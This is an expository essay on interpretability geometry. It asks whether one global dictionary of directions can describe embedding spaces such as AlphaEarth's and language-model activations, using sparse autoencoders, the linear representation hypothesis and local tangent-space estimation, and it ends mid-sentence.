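# Whether one global dictionary can describe an embedding space whose local geometry varies

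## Embeddings, manifolds, tangent spaces and dictionaries

A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence, a photograph or a year of satellite images, into a list of numbers. This list is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Interpretability researchers, who try to make trained networks understandable to people, want to know what these points mean. A common approach is to make one fixed list of meaningful directions, called a dictionary, and describe every vector as a combination of a few of them.

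Using one dictionary for a whole embedding space assumes that a direction means much the same thing everywhere in it. Measurements on satellite models and language models give some reason to doubt this, because the directions in which nearby vectors differ change from one region to another. Judging how far this undermines a single dictionary requires a few concepts from geometry and statistics.

### Embeddings

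An embedding is the vector that a trained network assigns to an input. Similar inputs usually get nearby vectors, but the individual numbers in a vector may not have meanings of their own.

AlphaEarth Foundations, a model from Google and Google DeepMind, assigns an embedding of 64 numbers to almost every 10-metre square of the Earth's land and shallow water, once for each calendar year from 2017 to 2024. Google DeepMind (2025) counts more than 1.4 trillion of these embeddings per year. Each embedding is a vector of length 1, so it is a point on a sphere in 64-dimensional space.

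The model's inputs are optical images from the Sentinel-2 and Landsat satellites and radar images from Sentinel-1. Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEarth Foundations*, trained it on about 3 billion image frames from 5.1 million sites, which took 56 hours on 512 of Google's TPU chips. The quantity that training minimised has four parts:

- The largest part penalises errors when small decoder networks rebuild measurements from the embedding. These include satellite images withheld from the input, and also elevation, climate, tree height, land cover and even gravity data that the model never receives as input.
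- A second part spreads the embeddings evenly over the sphere.
- A third penalises any difference between the embedding of a place computed from complete data and the one computed from data with gaps.
- The last, with a very small weight, pulls the embedding of a place towards that of text about it, taken from Wikipedia articles and records of species sightings.

If an embedding carries information about rainfall, the model has inferred it from pictures. The public dataset comes from a slightly later version of the model, trained with more data from Antarctica. On the dataset's page, Google warns that the 64 coordinates are "not independently interpretable", but describes the embeddings as "linearly composable", meaning that users can average them or do vector arithmetic with them and the results should keep their meaning. The second claim is strong because it implies that directions behave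 consistently across the whole planet.

Researchers call the corresponding vector inside a language model an activation. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a vector with thousands of entries, and passes these vectors through a series of layers before it predicts the next token. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of pausing the computation after "The keys on the table". The vector at the last token is an activation, and it should encode that the subject is plural, because the model has to assign "are" a higher probability than "is". Unlike AlphaEarth's vectors, which are a finished product for others to use, an activation is an intermediate result used only by the rest of the network.

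### Variance, curved sets and tangent spaces

Projecting a cloud of embeddings onto a straight axis through its centre gives one number per point, and the variance of these numbers measures how far the cloud spreads in that direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the axis with the most variance, then the axis with the most variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on. The axes are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the variances are its eigenvalues. If ten of 64 axes account for nearly all the variance, the cloud lies close to a flat ten-dimensional sheet.

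A manifold is a set, often curved, that looks like flat space of a fixed dimension when viewed closely enough around any point. A winding mountain road is a one-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space, because one number, the distance from its start, fixes a car's position on it. The tangent space at a point is the flat space that the manifold resembles there, made up of the directions in which one can move while staying on the manifold to first order. On the road, it is the line running straight ahead and straight behind, and its direction changes as the road bends.

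For points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 in the plane, PCA gives two equal variances of ½, so the set looks two-dimensional and has no preferred direction. For only the points within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of the rightmost point, (1, 0), the vertical variance is about 370 times the horizontal variance. PCA on this neighbourhood alone, known as local PCA, therefore picks out a single direction, the vertical, which is the tangent at (1, 0). At the top of the circle, (0, 1), local PCA picks out the horizontal, so two neighbourhoods of the same circle have perpendicular main directions.

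The word "manifold" is used more loosely for real networks. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use it to mean curved, low-dimensional structures on which the vectors appear to lie, and call this usage "partly convention" and "partly hope". They wrote sentences from templates in which little changed except a day, a temperature or a colour, collected the activations in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and ran PCA on them. The days of the week form a ring, and colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. When the researchers moved activations gradually from the centre of one cluster to another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly. This is evidence that the shape affects the model's behaviour and is not just an artefact of the plot.

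### Dictionaries and sparse codes

The directions in a dictionary are its atoms. Write them as the columns of a matrix D. To describe a vector x with the dictionary is to find a list of coefficients z, one per atom, such that

x ≈ Dz.

The list z is the code of x. It is sparse if most of its entries are zero, and the atoms with non-zero entries are its support.

Three atoms in the plane show how this works and how it can fail. Each has length 1, and they are 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The code z = (0, 2, 0) produces x = (−1, 1.73). Recovering z from x is harder because the three atoms sum to zero, so (1, 3, 1) and infinitely many other codes produce the same x. Choosing the sparsest code gives (0, 2, 0), since it is the only one that uses a single atom.

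A quick way to find that code is to take the inner product of x with each atom, which gives −1, 2 and −1, and replace negative numbers with zero, an operation called ReLU. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this works for any single active atom but runs into problems when several are active. If all three have the coefficient 1, then x is zero, and no method can distinguish this input from one with no active atoms. If the code is (1, 1, 0), the method returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right atoms but the wrong amounts.

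For a trained network nobody knows the atoms in advance. Dictionary learning is the task of inferring both D and the codes from a large collection of vectors. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that computes a code from each activation, rebuilds the activation from it, and adjusts itself to minimise

‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z).

The first term is the reconstruction error. R(z) is a penalty that grows as the code becomes less sparse, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Some versions instead cap the number of active atoms.

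A low value of this sum does not establish that the network itself uses these atoms. Levine writes that an SAE might recover the features the network uses, or it might impose a new coordinate system that merely makes the activations easier to describe. Mathematicians have proved that the true dictionary can be recovered, up to the order and scale of its atoms, if the codes are exactly sparse and their supports are varied enough. Features in real networks tend to occur together, so those proofs do not carry over directly.

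### More atoms than dimensions

The example above used three atoms in a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions. Dictionaries for language models exceed the number of perpendicular directions by much more. *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes from Anthropic, mentions an SAE that resolved 13 million features in one of the company's Claude models. In it, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah argued that this was far too few, because the SAE had features for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco while Claude had information about individual coffee shops there. He estimated that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found.

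The standard explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Levine illustrates the resulting interference with five atoms in a plane, 72 degrees apart. If two neighbouring atoms are active with coefficient 1, projecting their sum onto either one gives 1.31, and the extra 0.31 is interference from the other. A network can tolerate this as long as few features are active at once.

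Packing in more features than dimensions also causes much less interference in high-dimensional spaces than the pentagon suggests. The number of directions that are almost perpendicular, within any fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with the dimension. How many features a layer can hold depends on how the rest of the network reads them out. If at most k of m features are active at a time, a sparse-recovery algorithm can find them exactly using roughly k log(m/k) dimensions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that if each feature has to be readable by a fixed linear formula, the requirement rises to nearly k² times a logarithm of m. For a fixed k, both requirements grow only logarithmically with m, so the total number of features can be enormous.

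A very large dictionary does not by itself prove superposition, though it is often taken as proof. Whoever trains an SAE chooses how many atoms it has, and having more atoms than the model has dimensions shows only that some of their directions overlap. *Representational Capacity* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that the millions of interpretable features extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet must be nearly perpendicular, because they far outnumber the model's dimensions. Some of an SAE's atoms may also be pieces of a single curved concept, a possibility that Bhalla and colleagues investigate at length.

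### The linear representation hypothesis

Behind the use of dictionaries lies the linear representation hypothesis: a network represents concepts as directions in its space. In the form that Shi and colleagues use, an activation h for the input x is approximately

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … ,

where ρ₁(x) is the degree to which the input has some property, such as being written in French, and w₁ is a direction that stays the same for every input. The last condition is what makes the dictionary global.

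Researchers disagree about what else the hypothesis includes. Garg and colleagues separate the claim that activations are sums of this kind from the further claim that a linear formula can recover each property. The first claim can hold without the second, even in tiny examples. A single dimension can store two rare on-off features, one as +1 and the other as −1. Shi and colleagues show that a ReLU readout becomes almost perfect as these features become rarer, while the best linear readout never explains more than half of the variance of either. A weak result from a linear probe is therefore poor evidence that a feature is absent.

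In Anthropic's notes, Olah drew a different distinction, between the claim that every feature is one-dimensional and the claim that features are linear in the mathematical sense. Linear here means that when two features are present their vectors add, and when a feature is more intense its vector gets longer. He thought the second claim was much deeper, and it allows features with several dimensions. On a ring of weekdays, each point would have its own ray from the origin, with a fixed meaning along it. But the ring has infinitely many points, and there is no obvious choice of which rays to include in a finite dictionary.

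Even the second claim may have exceptions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes features whose position along a direction encodes a value such as the cosine of an angle. Doubling that value gives a different cosine rather than more of the same one, and if the result is larger than 1, it cannot be a cosine at all.

### One list for every region

Local PCA finds the directions in which the members of one neighbourhood differ, whereas a dictionary has one set of directions for all neighbourhoods. Can one dictionary describe two neighbourhoods whose important directions differ?

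In *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026) asked this question about the satellite embeddings. They wrote that if the principal components of the whole dataset also describe local variation, "a single global dictionary suffices"; if not, the interpretation has to change from place to place. They found that the local and global axes are largely unrelated. However, their dictionary was a table giving each of the 64 coordinates an environmental meaning, not a list of atoms. The circle also shows that the inference needs care. Its tangent takes every direction in the plane, yet two fixed axes locate every point on it exactly, although they provide no direction that always means "further round".

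That lack can matter a good deal to someone who works with a model through such a list. They read a concept by measuring how far an activation extends along a direction, and steer the model by adding a multiple of a direction to the activation. Sometimes a single direction serves both purposes well. Levine cites work on several chat models in which one direction predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and adding or subtracting it switches refusal on or off. But someone who learns what an atom means from examples in one region will misread vectors in another region if the meaning is different there. *PolyGandr* (2026) raises the same worry about image generators and other generative models, and suggests that steering them may require directions that vary from place to place.

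Steering is also harder on curved sets because a straight path leaves them. For example, the midpoint of the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is well inside the unit circle. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar effect in a language model whose predictions followed a bell curve. The researchers took activations for a bell curve with mean 300 and pushed them in a straight line towards those for one with mean 700 and the same width. When the predicted mean reached 500, the predictions were much more spread out than they should have been. Steering along the curved path moved the mean and kept the width roughly constant. In tests on models of up to 4 billion parameters, *Curveball Steering* (2026) likewise found that curved paths worked better than straight ones in many settings, most clearly for concepts whose activations are strongly curved.

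## Four meanings of "one global dictionary"

"One global dictionary" can stand for at least four claims about an embedding space, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched:

- The coordinate claim: each coordinate of the embedding has one meaning everywhere.
- The axis claim: one set of principal axes describes how points vary in every region.
- The concept claim: each concept, such as rainfall, has one direction everywhere.
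- The atom claim: one list of atoms is enough for all points, with each point using only a few of them.

Researchers do not always specify which meaning they intend. In *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, Javidnia (2026) writes that interpretability work often assumes "a single feature dictionary can explain a layer uniformly across contexts", a description that could fit the axis, concept or atom claim. Rahman and colleagues used a table that relies on the coordinate claim, tested the axis claim, and drew a conclusion about global dictionaries in general. The claims have different implications for tangent spaces, so a measurement that refutes one may be irrelevant to another.

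### One meaning for each coordinate

Suppose one coordinate of every embedding tracks soil moisture and another tracks elevation. Neighbouring points on a plain might differ mostly in moisture, and neighbouring points on a mountainside mostly in elevation. The two tangent spaces are then different, although each coordinate means the same thing in both places.

Tangent spaces also cannot confirm the coordinate claim. Shi and colleagues consider a network that stores two features on the two axes of a plane. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees changes the values a and b to (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2, so each coordinate now mixes both features. But the features' directions are still perpendicular, and rotating the plane back recovers the original values. The rotation also doesn't change the angle between any two tangent spaces, so those angles can't show whether individual coordinates have their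 own meanings.

Refuting the coordinate claim requires labelled data. For example, one could show that a coordinate rises with moisture in one region and falls with it in another. Refuting the claim would rule out fairly little, because the features may still have fixed directions that are not the coordinate axes.

### One set of principal axes

If the axis claim is true, local PCA gives the same leading axes in every neighbourhood. The principal angles between any two tangent spaces, which measure how far one is rotated from the other, should then all be close to zero, and large angles would refute the claim.

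They are large on the unit circle. The tangent at the point (cos θ, sin θ) has the direction (−sin θ, cos θ), which turns through every angle as θ goes round. A common measure of alignment is |cos|, the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between two directions. Between the tangent and the horizontal axis it is |sin θ|, and its average over the circle is 2/π ≈ 0.64. That may look high, but two random directions in a plane have the same average, so the tangent is as unrelated to the horizontal axis as it could be. Yet

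(cos θ, sin θ) = cos θ · (1, 0) + sin θ · (0, 1),

which means that two fixed atoms rebuild every point exactly. An SAE whose coefficients cannot be negative would need three, such as the three atoms 120 degrees apart in the earlier example, and would use at most two at a time.

So the axis claim fails in every small neighbourhood of the circle, although reconstruction succeeds. A weaker version of the claim holds because all the tangents lie in one plane, which PCA on the whole dataset would find. In general, one might hope that a large enough fixed set of axes spans nearly all local variation, even when the local axes turn within that span.

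*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests this on language-model activations with 768 entries. The researchers sorted 120,000 activations into 256 clusters and computed 16 principal axes for each cluster. They then rebuilt each of 30,000 new activations from the axes of up to 16 clusters, or at most 256 directions. This captured 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for the best 256 axes computed from all the data together, which is evidence against even the weaker version at this size. However, the axes of all 256 clusters form one fixed list of 4,096 directions, and each activation uses only a small part of it, so the same result fits the atom claim rather well.

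Local and global axes can also differ even when the local axes point the same way everywhere. In a long fence made of separate posts, the first PCA axis for all the points runs along the row, while the first axis for a single post is vertical. These axes are perpendicular, but every post has the same tangent, and the two directions together describe the variation everywhere. Comparing only the first local axis with the first global axis would wrongly suggest that the fence has no common set of axes.

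### One direction for each concept

The linear representation hypothesis is a version of the concept claim. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form, in which all features that a network uses have linear directions, from a weak form, in which some do. A single counterexample refutes the strong form, and *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) provides good counterexamples. Days of the week and months of the year lie on circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles when they add days or months to a date.

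The weak form is much harder to refute, because its defenders can always reply that the counterexample was not one of the "some". So Lee and colleagues propose testing the hypothesis for one stated model, layer, feature and dataset at a time. They also want researchers to distinguish between showing that a linear formula can read the feature from the activation and showing that the network uses this representation, so that changing it changes the output in the corresponding way.

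Their survey includes an example of how much the choice of feature matters. Researchers tried to use linear probes to read the state of each square from a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes that classified discs as black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes that classified them as the current player's or the opponent's were right 99% of the time. The players alternate, so the direction for "black" presumably reverses with every move, whereas the direction for "mine" stays fixed. If a concept's direction varies with context, the researcher may therefore have picked a different concept from the one the network uses.

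The results also depend on the test data. Word vectors from a method called GloVe completed 75% of analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" on one test, which suggested that many relations between words had consistent directions. On a larger benchmark with other kinds of relations, the figure was below 30%.

The concept claim implies little about tangent spaces. If rainfall has one direction, that direction should contribute to the tangent space where rainfall varies between neighbours, but it may be missing where rainfall is constant.

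Separate estimates of a concept's direction in different regions can disagree even when the direction is the same everywhere, so disagreement alone does not refute a global dictionary. On the circle, for example, the first coordinate gives horizontal position exactly, so this concept's direction is (1, 0) at every point. But if we fit a linear formula to a tiny neighbourhood, using a regression method that favours small coefficients, the fit picks up only the part of (1, 0) that lies along the tangent, because the neighbours vary almost entirely in that direction. This part points along (1, −1) at θ = 45 degrees and along (1, 1) at 135 degrees, so the two estimates are perpendicular.

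A better refutation would show that no single linear formula predicts the concept in all regions, although a separate formula works in each. To refute the claim that a network uses the direction, one would show that adding the same vector raises the property in one region but not in another.

Two replacements are available if the concept claim fails. The milder one, used in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), gives each concept a fixed subspace with several dimensions instead of a single direction. Weekdays would then have the same plane everywhere. The stronger one, from *Semantic Sections* (2026), treats a concept as a family of local directions, with rules for translating each into its neighbours. "Further round" on the circle is such a concept, and its arrow comes back unchanged after being carried once round the circle. An arrow that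 points across a Möbius strip comes back reversed after one trip round, so even a family of local directions cannot be made consistent there.

### One list of atoms, a few at a time

*Optimal Non-Linear Models for Sparsity and Sampling* (Aldroubi, Cabrelli and Molter, 2007) gives an exact geometric equivalent of the atom claim. If every vector in a collection combines at most n atoms from one list, the vectors fall into groups, each inside a flat subspace of at most n dimensions. Conversely, if the vectors lie in l such subspaces, taking n atoms from each gives one list of at most l × n atoms that works for all the vectors. One global dictionary and many local subspaces are thus two descriptions of the same data. The important question is how long the list has to be, which depends on how much the subspaces have in common.

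For example, a dictionary might have 200 perpendicular atoms, with each point using a random 10 of them with independently varying coefficients. There are about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose the ten, and each choice spans a different subspace. A small change in a point's coefficients moves it only within the span of its ten active atoms, so that span is its tangent space.

Two random points share 10 × 10/200 = 0.5 atoms on average. About 59% of pairs share no atoms and so have exactly perpendicular tangent spaces, 33% share one atom, and 8% share more. Over all pairs, projecting a direction from one tangent space onto the other keeps on average 5% of its squared length, the same as for two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 200-dimensional space. Someone who measured only this overlap would see no common structure, even though one dictionary is exactly right.

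The example needs at least 200 dimensions, and AlphaEarth's embeddings have 64. For d atoms of length 1 in m dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of d(d − m)/m on the sum of the squared cosines between different atoms, counting each pair in both orders. With 200 atoms in 64 dimensions, the average squared cosine is at least 0.011, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.1. If the atoms reach this minimum, the average overlap between tangent spaces rises from 5% to roughly 16%, again about the same as for random ten-dimensional subspaces in 64 dimensions.

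The atom claim therefore implies that tangent spaces rotate whenever different points use different atoms. The number of local dimensions should also vary if some points use more atoms than others. But the claim requires the same direction to reappear wherever the same atom is active, and the tangent space to stay fixed as long as the support does. It would count against the claim if tangent spaces turned smoothly while the support stayed the same, or if every new region required new atoms.

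The claim can also be refuted only if it limits the number of atoms active at once and the length of the dictionary. If all atoms may be active, the 64 coordinate axes can reconstruct every AlphaEarth embedding. If the dictionary may be as long as the dataset, each point can have its own atom. Aldroubi and colleagues rule out the second case by requiring a dictionary much shorter than the number of vectors, and they allow approximation within a stated error. With coefficients of either sign, two atoms represent every point on the circle exactly if both may be active, but if only one may be active at a time, keeping every error below 5% of the radius takes 32 atoms.

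Even a correct list of atoms does not guarantee that vector arithmetic works. *Structured Compressed Sensing* (2011) points out that the sum of two equally sparse vectors is generally less sparse than either one. In the example with 200 atoms, adding two points typically gives a vector with 19 or 20 active atoms, which no real input would produce.

### The shape that sparse sums make

Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, describe the geometry that the linear representation hypothesis implies if one takes it literally. Each activation h is a sum

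h = Σ aⱼcⱼ,

over a small set of active concepts, where the coefficients aⱼ are positive and the concept vectors cⱼ are nearly perpendicular. They call the set of all such sums a conic stratified manifold. It is conic because multiplying an activation by a positive number gives another member of the set. It is stratified because, unlike an ordinary manifold, it consists of flat pieces with different numbers of dimensions, which meet where a coefficient reaches zero.

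The corner of a room has this shape. If three concept vectors run from the corner along the three edges, and at most two are active at a time, the set consists of the floor and two walls. The tangent space is the same everywhere on the floor but changes abruptly where the floor meets a wall. The floor and that wall still share one tangent direction, along the edge where they meet, because both include the concept whose vector runs along that edge.

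On such a set, h always lies in its own tangent space, because h is a combination of the active concept vectors. On the unit circle, by contrast, the vector from the centre to a point is perpendicular to the tangent there. Mackey and colleagues use this contrast to separate linear from curved structure in language models. The test would need adapting for AlphaEarth, because every embedding has length 1 and cannot move along its own direction. Even with a perfect dictionary, a point with ten active atoms would have only nine tangent directions.

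Their weaker version of the hypothesis adds curved pieces:

h = Σ aⱼcⱼ + Σ pᵣ,

where each pᵣ is a point on some curved set, such as a ring of weekdays. Confusingly, they call this the weak linear representation hypothesis, a name that Lee and colleagues use for the claim that some features are linear. Bhalla and colleagues use nearly the same model, in which every part of the sum is a point on a manifold, and the original hypothesis is the special case where all the manifolds are rays from the origin.

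A point's tangent space now contains its active concept vectors and the tangents to its curved pieces. If h = 3c₁ + 2c₂ + p, where p lies on a unit circle centred on the origin in a plane perpendicular to both concept vectors, then projecting h onto its tangent space gives 3c₁ + 2c₂ and leaves p as the remainder. The tangent space still jumps when a concept becomes active or inactive, but it also turns smoothly as p moves round its circle, and only the smooth turning is evidence against the original version.

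The boundary between the two versions is less sharp than it looks from the formulas. The circle is also a sum of two atoms whose coefficients, cos θ and sin θ, cannot vary independently, and Mackey and colleagues note that strongly correlated coefficients can bend a flat piece into a curved one. Both atoms are active at most points on the circle, but there is only one tangent direction at each point. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* found that rings such as the one for months can emerge when a network compresses one-dimensional features. A ring in the activations therefore does not show whether its underlying parts are linear.

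### Rebuilding, naming and small moves

Which claim matters depends on how the dictionary will be used. Rebuilding vectors requires only the atom claim, and very different atoms can work. For example, any two directions that are not parallel can rebuild the circle. Bhalla and colleagues similarly argue that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must have preserved their geometry, but may not have organised it in a way people can interpret.

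Naming the parts of a vector also requires each atom to mean the same thing wherever it is active, which is the concept claim applied to whatever the atoms stand for. If the names belong to the coordinates themselves, as in the AlphaEarth table, naming requires the coordinate claim instead.

Shared names can make reconstruction worse. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) shows that an SAE applies one linear formula, plus a constant, to all inputs with the same support, so it is a collection of local maps that draw on a common list of atoms. The paper compares the SAE with the most accurate system that applies a separate formula of this kind in each region, which sorts the points into clusters and runs local PCA in each one. That system has no shared names, because the third number in one cluster's code is unrelated to the third number in another's. In a small demonstration with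 100 points in three clusters, the SAE was more accurate than the cluster centres alone and less accurate than the centres plus one local axis per cluster.

When the pieces are curved, a name needs two parts. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) separates which factors are present from where the activation lies within each of them. A useful description would be "weekday, at this angle", where the angle must be able to vary continuously.

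Describing how a vector changes under a small move requires its tangent space. If the axis claim held, one set of axes would serve for every point. If it does not, a global list of atoms can still help, because the tangent to the circle is

−sin θ · (1, 0) + cos θ · (0, 1).

The two atoms are the same as before, but their coefficients depend on the point's position, so describing its next step requires knowing where it is. Steering a model by adding the same vector everywhere requires the stronger form of the concept claim, in which the direction has the same effect on the output in every region.

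One can also learn a dictionary of moves directly. Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, made variants of a sentence, some that changed its meaning and others that changed only its wording. They subtracted the original activation from each variant's activation. They then looked for a set of atoms in which a few could together rebuild each change in meaning, and which responded as little as possible to the paraphrases. The atoms' directions are the same for all sentences, and a small network adjusts only their strengths to suit the starting sentence. Ahtesham and Zhong found that the atoms also worked for styles of paraphrase not in the training data.

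This is good evidence that one list can describe many small changes in meaning. It is weaker evidence that local directions stay fixed, because the method keeps each atom's direction constant and each change can use a different few atoms. In effect, Ahtesham and Zhong applied the atom claim to differences between vectors, and their results are compatible with tangent spaces that vary greatly from sentence to sentence.

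## Measuring local dimension and local directions

Researchers estimate the tangent space at a point from nearby embeddings, and the result depends on how many neighbours they use, how noisy the data are and how many directions they keep. Some of the turning that a study reports between tangent spaces at different points may therefore come from the method.

### Local PCA step by step

For a point x in a space of m dimensions, local PCA works as follows:

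1. Choose neighbours x₁, …, xₖ, either the k points closest to x or all points within a fixed distance of it.
2. Subtract their mean x̄ from each of them.
3. Form the covariance matrix C = (1/k) Σ (xⱼ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)ᵀ.
4. Compute its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₘ and the matching eigenvectors.
5. Keep the first d eigenvectors. The flat space they span is the estimated tangent space.

This yields the d-dimensional flat sheet with the smallest total squared distance to the neighbours (Zhang and Zha, *Principal Manifolds and Nonlinear Dimension Reduction via Local Tangent Space Alignment*).

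The way neighbourhoods are chosen can affect comparisons between regions. With a fixed number of neighbours, k, neighbourhoods are wide where data are sparse and narrow where they are dense, so a difference in density can look like a difference in geometry. A fixed radius avoids this but leaves some points with very few neighbours. After centring, k points span at most k − 1 dimensions, so five neighbours can reveal at most four directions.

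Methods also differ in how they centre the neighbours. Tyagi, Vural and Frossard (2012), in *Tangent Space Estimation for Smooth Embeddings of Riemannian Manifolds*, subtract x instead of the neighbours' mean, because the tangent space has to pass through x. On a short arc of a circle, all the neighbours lie on one side of the tangent, and centring on x more than doubles the variance that PCA measures perpendicular to the tangent.

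The choice of d is the least settled step. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, list many rules for choosing it and warn that the result can be very sensitive to the threshold. For example, if the eigenvalues are 5, 3, 1.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, keeping those above the average gives two dimensions, keeping enough to explain 90% of the variance gives three, and keeping enough to explain 95% gives four.

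Local estimates of dimension are noisy, so researchers often use their mean or median as the dimension of the whole dataset (Ju, 2020, *Geometric Foundations of Data Reduction*). This is reasonable if the dimension is the same everywhere, but it discards any real variation between regions.

### Too few neighbours or too many

If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each direction to points on a circle of radius 1, the points within 0.05 radians of a chosen position have only 1.3 times as much variance along the tangent as across it. PCA on a handful of these points can easily give the wrong axis. Widening the neighbourhood to 0.5 radians raises the ratio to 21. At 1.5 radians it falls to 5.7, because the curve bends far away from its tangent and PCA detects a second direction.

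Kaslovsky and Meyer (2011), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Tangent Space Perturbation*, derived a limit on the error that shows both effects. They assume that k neighbours fill a region of radius r evenly and that each coordinate has noise with standard deviation σ. Leaving out constants that set the probability with which the limit holds, the error is at most 1/√k times a term that depends on noise and curvature, divided by the gap

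r²/(d + 2) − Kr⁴/(2(d + 2)²(d + 4)) − σ²(√d + √(m − d)).

The first term is the neighbours' variance along each tangent direction. The second allows for the variance that curvature creates at right angles to the tangent space, and the third allows for noise. If the manifold bends equally in every direction, like a circle of radius 1/κ, then K = 2d(m − d)κ². The result guarantees nothing unless the gap is positive, however many neighbours are used. When the gap is positive, more neighbours help through the factor 1/√k.

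For a ten-dimensional manifold in 64 dimensions, the first term is 0.083r² and the third is 10.5σ². Even without curvature, the gap closes once σ exceeds 9% of the radius. Enlarging the neighbourhood helps until the curvature term, which grows as r⁴, takes over. Some radius with a positive gap exists only if

Kσ² < (d + 4)/(2(√d + √(m − d))),

which in this example requires the noise in each coordinate to be less than about 2.5% of the radius of curvature, 1/κ. Local PCA may still do better than this guarantee.

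The best radius also varies with local curvature and noise, so a single radius for the whole dataset can produce accurate tangent spaces in one region and nearly random ones in another.

Tyagi and colleagues studied how many points are enough when there is no noise. In their general result, the safe width of a neighbourhood shrinks in proportion to 1/(dκ√m), while the number of points needed inside it grows as d² log m. Going from five local dimensions to ten halves the width and quadruples the number of points needed. These requirements conflict in a fixed dataset, because halving the width of a ten-dimensional neighbourhood leaves only about one in 1,000 of its points.

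Curvature tilts the estimate when the surface is less symmetrical than a perfectly parabolic one, which curves away equally on opposite sides of x. Tyagi and colleagues show that some of this tilt can remain however many points one collects, unless the neighbourhood also shrinks.

### Using the whole dataset to estimate a tangent space

*Robust Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization* (Kohli, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called LEGO, which keeps neighbourhoods small and uses the rest of the dataset to reduce noise. LEGO first links nearby points into a network and builds a matrix called the graph Laplacian from it. Each eigenvector of this matrix gives every data point one number, so it is a function on the dataset. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues vary slowly from point to point.

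At each point, LEGO estimates the gradient of several of these slow functions, the direction in which each increases fastest. It does this by comparing differences in the function's value with differences in position among the point's neighbours. It then smooths the gradients across the dataset, puts each point's gradients into a matrix, and takes the matrix's d main directions as the tangent space at that point.

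Slow functions are useful because they mostly vary along the manifold. Consider a strip 10 units long and 0.5 wide, where the length is the real structure and the width is noise. The eigenvalues of the smooth version of the Laplacian are

(iπ/10)² + (jπ/0.5)²,

where i counts half-waves along the strip and j counts half-waves across it. The slowest function that varies across the strip has the same eigenvalue as the one with 20 half-waves along it. Nineteen slower functions therefore have gradients that point purely along the strip. Kohli and colleagues proved a general version of this for noise that surrounds a smooth manifold like a thin tube.

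LEGO recovered the known tangent spaces much more accurately than local PCA on a rolled-up sheet with 10,700 points and on part of a torus with 3,617, and its advantage grew with the noise. This comparison puts local PCA at a disadvantage because, like LEGO, it had only 9 or 14 neighbours per point, and larger neighbourhoods would have averaged out more noise. Both methods were also tested on 8,100 noisy photographs of two puppets turning at different speeds, which have two underlying angles. LEGO found most of the variation in two directions, while local PCA spread it over several.

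LEGO does not distinguish a narrow direction from a noisy one, a weakness that matters for embeddings. The rolled-up sheet was much longer than it was wide, and with only 10 or 20 functions LEGO missed the real, short direction. Because LEGO smooths gradients across the dataset, its tangent spaces also probably turn less abruptly than the true ones where different flat pieces meet.

### Counting directions from variance

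The participation ratio avoids the choice of a threshold:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λₘ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₘ²).

It equals 3 for three eigenvalues of 1, and it equals 1 when only one eigenvalue is above zero. For the six eigenvalues in the earlier example, it is 2.8.

The participation ratio for eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1 is 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 2. A cloud with these eigenvalues is a solid ellipsoid, twice as long as it is wide, with a local dimension of 3. It has no curvature, and its participation ratio is lower than its dimension only because the variance is uneven. The circle has a participation ratio of 2, which is higher than its local dimension of 1.

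The participation ratio of a flat cloud cannot exceed its dimension. If a whole dataset's participation ratio is clearly higher than its local dimension, and the local estimate is accurate, the data do not fill a single flat sheet. But the data need not be curved. In the earlier example, where each point uses ten of 200 atoms, every piece is flat, yet the local dimension is 10 and the overall participation ratio is about 200.

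Computing the ratio from a small neighbourhood adds another error. If a cloud has the same variance in all 64 directions, its participation ratio is 64, but a sample of 100 points typically gives about 39. By chance, some of the sample's eigenvalues are much larger than others, so the variance appears to be concentrated in fewer directions.

### Counting dimensions from distances

Another way to count dimensions is to ask how quickly a neighbourhood fills up as it grows. Doubling the radius takes in about 2 times as many points on a line, 4 times as many on a surface and 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, turned this into a formula for the dimension near x:

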